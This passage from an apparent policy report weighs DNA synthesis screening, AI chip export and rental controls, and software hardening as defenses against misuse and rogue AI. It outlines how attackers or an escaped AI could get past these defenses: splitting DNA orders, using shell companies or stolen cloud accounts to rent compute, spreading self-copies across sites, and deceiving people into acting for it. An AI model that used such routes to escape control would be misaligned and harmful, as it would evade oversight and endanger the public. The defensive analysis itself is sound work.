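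*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies that want US customers would have to comply. A rule covering all US sales would create a stronger incentive than NSTM-6, which affects only sales to federally funded laboratories.

### Ways around the line

The easiest way to evade screening is to order from a provider that does not screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers worldwide, of which only a small fraction have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and a count of companies does not show how much DNA each one sells. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's providers are in China, so American and European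 rules would not cover a large part of the market.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", so that an attacker cannot easily find out which companies might let an order through.

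Attackers are less likely to get a dangerous order through if they don't know which providers screen. Suppose 80 percent of providers screen, and each of those catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who picks a provider at random gets the order through 28 percent of the time, while one who knows which providers don't screen gets it through every time. A certification scheme may help attackers find those providers, because buyers have to know which providers are certified. Some uncertified providers may screen too, so the attacker would still face some uncertainty.

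Benchtop synthesizers let users bypass the companies. NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that the rule does not cover the many machines already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines.

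Split orders are a different problem, because every piece passes through the line. Each company sees only its own orders, so it may be unable to tell that other companies are supplying the remaining parts. The stricter stage of the 2024 framework would have required ways to detect short sequences that could combine into a dangerous one. According to 王, Esvelt still considers orders split among several suppliers a weakness of the new policy. NSTM-6 requires verified screening tools to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could let investigators connect reports from different companies. This helps only if at least one company's software flags its piece.

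Finally, some harms don't require synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without building it from scratch. An AI system that attacks power grids or manipulates officials does not need to order DNA.

### How fast the line can move

Unlike the Maginot Line, which was concrete, DNA synthesis screening is mostly software. Its operators can change what it catches without rebuilding anything, and an update to a screening tool can reach every company that uses it. But screening also depends on rules and machines, and how fast it can adapt is limited by how fast each part can change, which varies greatly.

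| What had to change | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening software, to catch AI-redesigned proteins | First test, around October 2023 | Study of updated tools published, October 2025 | At most 2 years |
| US rule for federally funded buyers | Presidential order, May 2025 | New policy issued, November 2026 | 18 months |
| The same rule, in full force | Presidential order, May 2025 | October 2027 | About 29 months |
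| Benchtop machines already in use | Policy encourages exchanges, November 2026 | No deadline | Open-ended |

Rule changes can also fall behind schedule. The stricter stage of the 2024 framework would have required companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. On October 2, 2026, eleven days before that stage was due, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it.

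The next change, recognizing a dangerous function in an unfamiliar sequence, is harder than the last because software has to predict what the protein would do. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry greatly limit which proteins work at all, and proposes starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues (2026) report that early efforts are under way but that no such tool is ready for use. They add that for short fragments, a tool would probably also need information about the customer and other orders.

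A reserve can act on an attack that is already under way, while a revised line protects only against later ones. The relevant comparison for the two-year limit is therefore Toner's adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, rather than time to harm, which is the comparison for a reserve's response time. Until the update, anyone with protein design software might have found the hole in the screening tools. The researchers found it before any known attacker did, and the weakness of the design tools probably also gave some protection. The line kept up with protein design at the pace of 2023 to 2025, but it might not if design tools improved sharply within a few months.

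Updates to screening software could be more useful if companies keep records of past orders. A company that keeps its orders for eight years could run old ones through the new software and find a dangerous sequence that it shipped before the update. Finding it would not bring the DNA back, but it could lead investigators to the buyer.

### Delay and exposure

Nobody seriously claims that screening can stop every attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents a free, automated screening system that also works with benchtop synthesizers. The paper estimates that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. The case for funding screening depends on how it affects the attackers who get past it.

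It makes their plans riskier. In the example where 28 percent of dangerous orders get through, suppose a plan needs one order from each of three providers that the attacker picks at random. If each company recognizes its piece as often as it would a whole order, and their mistakes are independent, all three orders get through only about 2 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one company has a name, a delivery address and a reason to call the FBI. Esvelt's test shows that companies recognized the pieces far less often than this in 2023, so the 2 percent figure shows what good screening could achieve.

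Fear of prison may not deter a rogue AI as it might a human misuser, but it could deter a person the AI pays or deceives into placing the order. A flagged order could also be the first sign that an AI has escaped control, and it would come before anyone is infected, when responders have the most time. An AI that is good at hacking might avoid being flagged by attacking the screening software, which is the fourth response in RAND's study of armed groups. Providers therefore need good computer security as well as good screening lists.

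Like metal detectors at airports, screening can be worth having even if some attackers switch to another method. It helps most against people with modest resources. Esvelt hopes NSTM-6 will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain what they need.

Screening costs little compared with the harm of a pandemic. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports on a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Nobel laureates, urged Congress to make screening mandatory and to require records that let investigators trace orders. They called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures. AI companies have a reason to favor a mandate, since most of the burden falls on DNA providers, but major DNA companies have also endorsed legislation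 for the whole US market.

Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Screening needs staff and money too. NIST has to write the standards, verify the software and test the suppliers, and the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, says it is uncertain whether the money will arrive.

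## Controls on computing power

DNA screening defends against only one route of attack, but an AI system needs computers for any of them. Developers train and run the largest systems on specialized processors called AI chips. Controls on computing power, or compute, limit who can buy or rent these chips, and some would let a government know where the chips are.

### Why governments can control chips

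Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market, and chip factories rely on equipment from a handful of suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chips are also physical goods, so somebody has to ship them and install them in buildings that inspectors can visit. Leading developers need enormous numbers of them. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters that train the best models may contain hundreds of thousands.

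Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium, a policy they call compute security. Their main evidence is a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that more compute makes a better model, but it does not settle how long a particular ability stays expensive, and Toner disagrees with them about that.

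### Licenses and location checks

Under US export rules, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the applications. Its policy has both loosened and tightened within a year. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

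BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion (buyers passing chips on to someone who isn't allowed to have them). Companies with American parents are exempt there, subject to some reporting. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the repeal also removes an export control on model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run a copy of the model.

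A license covers the declared destination, but checking whether the chips stayed there is a separate task. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. An amendment text of June 28, 2026, from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips covered by the act.

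The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a signal from the chip. For the signal, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must come from within 600 kilometers. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometers, which they consider enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country. That accuracy would distinguish Malaysia from most of China but not from neighboring Singapore.

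The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff did not put this in writing. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031.

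The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contains the act and two others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Party leaders in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the measures on December 3, 2026.

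### Identity checks and training thresholds

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. It adds that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give the agency authority over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that authority. Congress has not passed the bill, so the rule may be open to challenge in court.

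Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or in Macau. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide 12 million units, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

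This rule makes data centers check their customers' identities. A chip supplier must collect records of those checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If a data center will not provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even after receiving its chips, a data center must get a license before it starts renting large amounts of compute to a restricted company.

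Reporting thresholds depend on the size of a training run rather than on the customer. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

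At 16 bits per operation, the rental limit of 12 million units equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, which is typical, a company renting just under the limit would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than 10 years to reach 10^26. The rental limit therefore hinders a company training a very large model but leaves plenty of room for someone who only wants to run one.

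### What a rogue AI would need

These controls mainly target states and companies. A rogue AI that wanted to train a more capable successor would need about as many chips as a company would, and it would face the same obstacles. But an escaped AI may only want to run more copies of itself, which requires no new training.

If one copy of the AI needs eight chips, the 750 chips that a Chinese company can rent without a license would run more than 90 copies. The limit would apply to the AI only if it rented on behalf of a company headquartered in a listed country. An American shell company whose only officer is a person the AI has hired or invented could pass a customer check designed to find Chinese owners.

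| Control | Effect on a state or company training a large model | Effect on a rogue AI that needs hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses | Limit how many chips it can buy | Small, because the AI can use chips that are already installed in permitted countries |
| Location checks | Expose chips that have moved to a banned country | Small, because the chips it rents or hijacks stay where they are supposed to be |
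| Identity checks | Stop a restricted company from renting large amounts abroad | Potentially large, if the checks establish which person is behind every account |
| Training thresholds | Show regulators who is training at large scale | None, unless the AI trains a large successor and somebody reports the run |

Some features Hendrycks and colleagues propose would matter more. Chips could be made to connect only to a list of approved chips, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. They could also be made to stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh cryptographic signature. By withholding signatures, the issuer could in principle cut off a rogue AI that is already running. Hendrycks and colleagues believe manufacturers could add such features through firmware, the low-level software on a chip, without redesigning the hardware. Toner considers them promising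 for verifying agreements between the United States and China but says they need much more technical work.

### Ways around the controls

Smuggling is the oldest way around export controls. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, says the defendants in one US case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. In another case, announced on March 25, 2026, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That is more than $280,000 per chip, so the figure may count complete servers instead of single processors. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that on December 1 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China, but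 said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, but the government has licensed far more than the March case involved. Even if each of the 600 items in that case was a server with eight chips, the government approved more than 180 times as many chips for Chinese buyers. The strength of this line depends at least as much on what a government permits as on what smugglers get past it.

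Inspections help only if companies don't expect them. Rehman (2026), who says she has no experience in law, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version of the bill refers to "periodic" audits, which a company could prepare for by moving chips beforehand. The Commerce Department could also choose a mechanism other than audits, and if it relied on company statements, it would be trusting the companies under suspicion.

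Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that allegedly helped provide restricted chips to China. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until about a year later, on November 23, 2026, Lau and colleagues report.

The November rule was meant to stop restricted companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad. Data centers that already sell large amounts of compute to these companies have 90 days to get a license. But BIS applies the limit to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, which share workloads or computing resources. A company could stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. If the company then trained a single model across all of them, the sites would arguably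 count as linked, but each provider would see only its own part. Companies that sell DNA face the same problem when someone splits an order among them. Training across many sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between buildings are slower than those inside one. Copies of a finished model can each work independently, so a rogue AI that was only adding copies would lose little by spreading them across sites.

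A rogue AI that is good at hacking could get past identity checks by using stolen cloud accounts or hijacked machines. A stolen account belongs to a real customer who has already passed the check and who gets the bill. Criminals have used other people's cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency. An unusually high bill might be the first thing anyone notices. Ordinary account security and monitoring by cloud providers do more to protect against this than any export rule.

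Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market where it can improve its own chips. If he is right, the controls will in time create a supply of chips that US rules do not reach and the United States cannot track. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but supporters of the controls have no easy answer to it. The Match Act, which would slow China's production of its own chips, is partly an attempt to answer it.

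Efficiency gains weaken the controls even if nobody evades them. In the GPT-3 example from the start, cheaper hardware and better methods together cut the cost of matching a model to a tenth within two years. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a factor of eight in two years. At either rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 750 in four to five years, and a company could then rent the chips without a license.

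A delay of four or five years would be useful, but it applies only to someone who has to train the model. Others can wait for a company to release a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download and run with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In August 2025 it estimated that abilities seen only in leading models become available on a single gaming chip within about a year.

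### Toner and Hendrycks on whether to try

Toner's objection to long-term controls starts from these falling costs. The most advanced model gets more expensive to train each year, so a government can track who is building such systems by watching a small number of huge clusters. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. A government that wants to prevent anyone from having a model that could help a novice engineer smallpox, for example, is therefore trying to control something that needs less hardware every year.

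She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that controls on AI would likewise become more invasive as they became less effective. She would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare society for the ability.

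Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about terrorists and small hostile states. They anticipate some objections by acknowledging that their controls would be imperfect. Their firmware features are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and each new generation of chips could have better security built in. They also propose protecting model weights from theft and making AI services refuse dangerous requests. They think terrorists with capable AI could do so much harm that several lines of defense are worth having even if each one sometimes fails.

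The two positions differ less on individual measures than on how long those measures will work. Toner approves of keeping new models private for a while and thinks export controls can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists permanently. If an AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, Toner's position is stronger, because chips will not stay scarce enough. Compute would matter for longer if attackers had to outdo defenders who have better models and more chips. Some people have made that argument to Toner, who thinks it holds in some cases but calls it one element of her own strategy.

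This second consideration gives compute controls a more modest purpose against a rogue AI. They might limit how many copies of itself an escaped AI could run, though they would be unlikely to stop it from running at all. Limiting copies matters because ninety could cover far more targets at once than one could.

### How long the buffer lasts

An attacker will take the quickest way to get a dangerous ability, so the buffer is only as long as the shortest delay. For an attacker who can download a model, that is the open-weight lag of about three months, plus any time the developer spent on the closed model after first noticing the ability in it. For someone limited to a gaming chip, it is closer to a year. Toner roughly estimated that moving from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip would take "a couple of years". These figures are averages over general ability, and the lag on a particular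 skill, such as finding software flaws, may be longer or shorter. A developer that chose to keep its best open model private would lengthen the buffer for everyone else.

Defensive projects often take longer than that.

| Project | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Data centers get licenses for existing customers under the November 2026 rule | 90 days |
| Basic security mechanisms on exported chips under the Chip Security Act | Up to 1 year after enactment |
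| Repair of DNA screening software after the 2023 test | At most 2 years |
| DNA screening duty for federally funded buyers, from presidential order to full force | About 29 months |
| Stronger security features on chips under the House committee's version of the act | Up to about 4 years after enactment, by Rehman's reading |

Only the first can be done in three months, and it is paperwork. Congress has yet to pass the chip bill, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, so its timetable has not begun. In three months, defenders could use a new model to look for flaws in widely used software before attackers have a model as good. They could also hand out masks from an existing stockpile or warn hospitals and power companies, but they could not create the stockpile or replace a power company's old computers in that time.

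So preparation has to begin before the ability appears. Toner sees two ways to gain time. One is to delay the spread of a new ability, for example by keeping models private, and compute controls can help a little with that. The other is to predict when it will appear. If tests show that a model is close to being able to help novices make a known pathogen, defenders can start work then. Citing OpenAI's own evaluations, she thought leading models were already that close when she wrote. A prediction made a year in advance would extend a three-month buffer to 15 months, and no chip rule is likely to add as much as a year.

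Toner limits her argument to misuse. She says she is much less optimistic that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. There is also no buffer if the AI that escapes is a developer's newest model, because the first system with a dangerous ability is then the attacker. A buffer could still help against later rogue AIs that people run from downloaded weights.

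## Hardened software and infrastructure

A rogue AI with plenty of chips still has to get into other people's systems before it can do harm through them. If Libicki is right that every intrusion uses a pathway somebody left open, defenders can close many of these pathways before anyone attacks. Engineers call this hardening, and the four main methods are memory-safe programming languages, mathematical proofs about code, disconnection from networks, and physical safety devices that work whatever the computers do.

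### Memory-safe languages

Most operating systems and web browsers are written largely in C and C++, languages in which the programmer has to manage the computer's memory. A mistake may make a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has already given up. An attacker who can trigger the mistake may be able to overwrite other data and take over the machine. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects most code with such mistakes, and automatic checks catch much of the rest while the program runs.

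Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out one class of flaws but not the others. A program that doesn't check whether a user may open a file has the same flaw in Rust as in C.

Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, its phone operating system, and fixed it before release (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, and one flaw is a very small sample. But even if the Rust code contained 99 more, it would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. Android's developers also withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, so the safer language did not slow them down.

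Google got most of this benefit without rewriting its old code. Google (2024) reported that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that the number left in a piece of code decays exponentially as it ages. According to The Hacker News (2025), writing new code in safer languages was therefore enough to cut Android's yearly memory-safety flaws from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later, even though the total amount of unsafe code grew.

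But the half-life of flaws depends on who is looking for them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, many of them ten or twenty years old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Old code had seemed safe partly because nobody had searched it with tools this good, so leaving it alone is riskier now than it was in 2024.

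AI can also do the rewriting. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. In Zig, as in C, programmers manage memory by hand. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has a reason to present the result favorably. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Anthropic's own programming tool has used the new version since June 17, 45 days after the work began. That is well under the roughly three months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

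The bill comes to about 31 cents a line, so 10 million lines would cost about $3 million at that rate. But Bun had some 60,000 tests that did not depend on the programming language, so Sumner could check that the new code behaved like the old. The control software of a 30-year-old water plant may have no such tests, and its operators cannot experiment freely while the plant is supplying a city.

Even a complete rewrite in Rust leaves gaps in protection, because code that talks directly to hardware or C libraries has to switch off some of Rust's checks, in blocks marked "unsafe". These blocks make up about 4 percent of the Rust code in both Android and Bun, and Bun still includes several large C and C++ libraries. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in such a block in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on a shared computer.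 A malicious customer could have used the flaw to corrupt the host's memory, but the model did not manage to turn it into a working break-in. In Android's one near-miss, a second protection around blocks of memory would have turned an attack into a crash.

### Proofs about code

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification says for every possible input, whereas tests can try only some inputs.

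The best-known trial used an autonomous Boeing helicopter called the Little Bird. In 2013 professional penetration testers hired by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attacked it and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a verified microkernel of only about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program can use which memory and devices. Researchers had proved that, in a correctly configured system, no component can alter data unless the access rules allow it to.

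The engineers first ran the old software unchanged on top of seL4, a step that added no security by itself. They then split it into compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most important parts as small, separate components. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers expected it to have flaws.

The attackers tried again in February 2017, while the helicopter was flying with people aboard. They had all the code and documentation and full control of the camera's compartment, and somebody had plugged in an infected USB stick during maintenance. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that they took over some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. From the camera's compartment, they could at worst send false camera data, which the next component checked. Gernot (2021) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that hackers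 at the 2021 DEF CON security conference failed to break into a small drone from the same program. People who built or funded the technology wrote these accounts, but the 2017 test gave the attackers much more help than a real intruder would have.

The project was expensive, at $18 million over four and a half years according to Computerworld, and adoption has been slow. Collins Aerospace (2025) was still reporting an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software eight years after the flight.

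The engineers acknowledge that the proofs have limits. They do not cover timing channels, which let an attacker work out a secret from how long an operation takes. They assume that the hardware behaves as described, and the security design for the program's research drone excluded radio jamming. Above all, the kernel can enforce only separation. It can keep the camera from steering the helicopter, but it cannot check whether the component that is allowed to steer does so sensibly. Many drones also receive commands through a protocol with its own security flaws, and *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens drones built on this approach.

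Cryptographic software can have bugs in code that its proofs don't cover. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries whose makers advertised formal verification. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, the company behind one of the libraries, acknowledges two bugs in a pre-release version in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. One was in an unverified wrapper and the other in fallback code for certain processors. Cryspen reports that nobody had yet found any bugs in the verified code.

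Later findings challenge that defense. By April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects, some of which came from wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (false starting assumptions). Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, adds that the tool that translates the Rust code for the proof can change the code's meaning, so the proof may be about a slightly different program. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so all of these findings come from one critic. None of the mistakes he describes refutes a correct proof, because in each case the proof was missing, mistaken, or about something else.

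### Disconnected networks and physical limits

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. It rules out attacks over the internet, however clever, but it doesn't stop anything that people carry in. A flash drive carried in by hand infected US military networks in 2008. The malicious program Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, wrecked an estimated 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges on a network with no internet connection, and it most likely got in the same way. Disconnected systems also need repairs and updates, and each one is a chance to bring something in.

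Physical safety engineering assumes that the attacker will get in. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* describes the approach of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out how the plant delivers them, and then make the most catastrophic failures impossible to trigger digitally. The plant can stay connected as long as the worst possible outcome is limited.

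Suppose a tank bursts at 40 bar and has a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 10. An attacker who controls every computer in the plant can turn up the heaters and falsify the gauges, but the pressure will not reach 40 as long as the valve can release steam faster than the heaters make it. The valve has no software to hack. If it needed a signal from a digital sensor to open, the attacker might be able to disable it. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the controllers dedicated to shutting the plant down in an emergency. The intrusion was discovered because the shutdown system tripped.

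Steffenson gives no figures for how much harm such redesigns have prevented, which would be hard to measure because successful attacks on physical plants are rare. The redesigns also leave gaps. A relief valve protects against an explosion but does not keep the electricity on. An attacker who wants a blackout might even use safety devices to shut down many plants at once. Poor maintenance can also leave a valve stuck.

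### Limits on any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the think tank RAND, hypothesize in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be subject to limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can design defenses that rely on those limits. Some people disagree, arguing that hardening software and infrastructure won't matter against an AI far more intelligent than any human attacker.

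Their example is a secret message that an AI wants to read. As the assumed AI becomes more capable, the defenders move the keys offline, shield the room against radio signals, switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. With a pad, the sender shifts each letter by a random amount that only the sender and the recipient know. If the AI intercepts the letters QXB, the message could be CAT or DOG or any other three letters, because each of them has exactly one set of shifts that turns it into QXB. No amount of computing helps the AI, because the intercepted text contains no information about which message was sent. The pad has to be truly random, as long as the message, secret, and never reused.

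Most encryption has a weaker guarantee than the one-time pad, whose security is mathematically proven. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried 10^30 of them every second would need about 2 × 10^39 years on average to find the right one. That rules out guessing, but the security of ordinary encryption also depends on a well-tested but unproven assumption that there is no mathematical shortcut. An AI much better at mathematics than people might find one.

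One critic of the RAND paper argues that people have already beaten several of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and someone who holds a key or guards a shielded room may be talked into helping. The critic adds that the paper's proposed security reviews would take years, too long if AI improves quickly, and that a serious effort would have to cover weapons, water, food, power plants and vehicles worldwide.

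Stuxnet got past physical isolation because somebody carried a drive into the plant. Vermeer and Heitzenrater separate the basic building blocks of security from the practices people follow in using them, and the critic's examples are failures of practice. That distinction is a fair defense of the hypothesis, but it doesn't help a plant manager much, because people still have to use the building blocks. The RAND proposal addresses human failures by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had a 30 percent chance of fooling each of four people, and their mistakes were independent, it would fool all four less than 1 percent of the time. Its chances could be much higher if it forged an order from a boss whom all four trust, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

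The critic's point about time is harder to answer, because replacing equipment everywhere does take years. But the RAND paper does not claim that safeguards would hold forever. Each layer is meant to slow the attacker, use up its computing power and raise the chance of detection, so that people can respond. In this report's terms, the layers are a wall that gives a reserve time to arrive. Under the earlier simple model of random delays, suppose hardening doubles the average time to harm from 24 to 48 hours. A reserve that takes 24 hours on average to arrive would then have a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, up from a half, even if the responders get no faster.

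### Who gains from better bug-finders

Buterin expects more than delay, arguing in *My response to AI 2027* that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defenders. In his view, an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws at first. Once developers have equally good tools, they can run them on every program before releasing it, and there will be little left to find. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view. One piece of his evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, comes from an AI-generated survey and deserves little weight.

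He expects some bugs to remain for two reasons. Human intentions are complicated, so a program may meet its developers' specification and still not do what they wanted. Companies will also use some of their new efficiency to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither reason applies to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive". The second does seem weaker there, but the first may not be. A power grid's control system is complicated to specify, and even the much simpler cryptographic libraries had false specifications.

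The strength of Buterin's argument depends on how thorough the search is and how much code there is to search. Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and the developer's and attacker's tools each independently find any given flaw 90 percent of the time. The developer misses five on average, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If both tools find 99.9 percent of flaws, the attacker's chance drops to about 5 percent. If the tools stay at 90 percent but the program is small enough to have only one flaw, the chance is 9 percent. Equal tools therefore favor the developer only when they are nearly perfect or the critical code is short, which is a good argument for small, separate cores like seL4.

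The assumption of independence is pessimistic, since similar tools will often find the same flaws, but it is not absurd. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Developers can improve their odds by running more searches than the attacker can afford.

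Carlini and colleagues agree with Buterin about the long run. They predict that defenders will gain most once developers fix bugs before new code ships, but they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous". When they wrote, developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. Quickly repairing systems already in use is a job for the defenders who respond to attacks.

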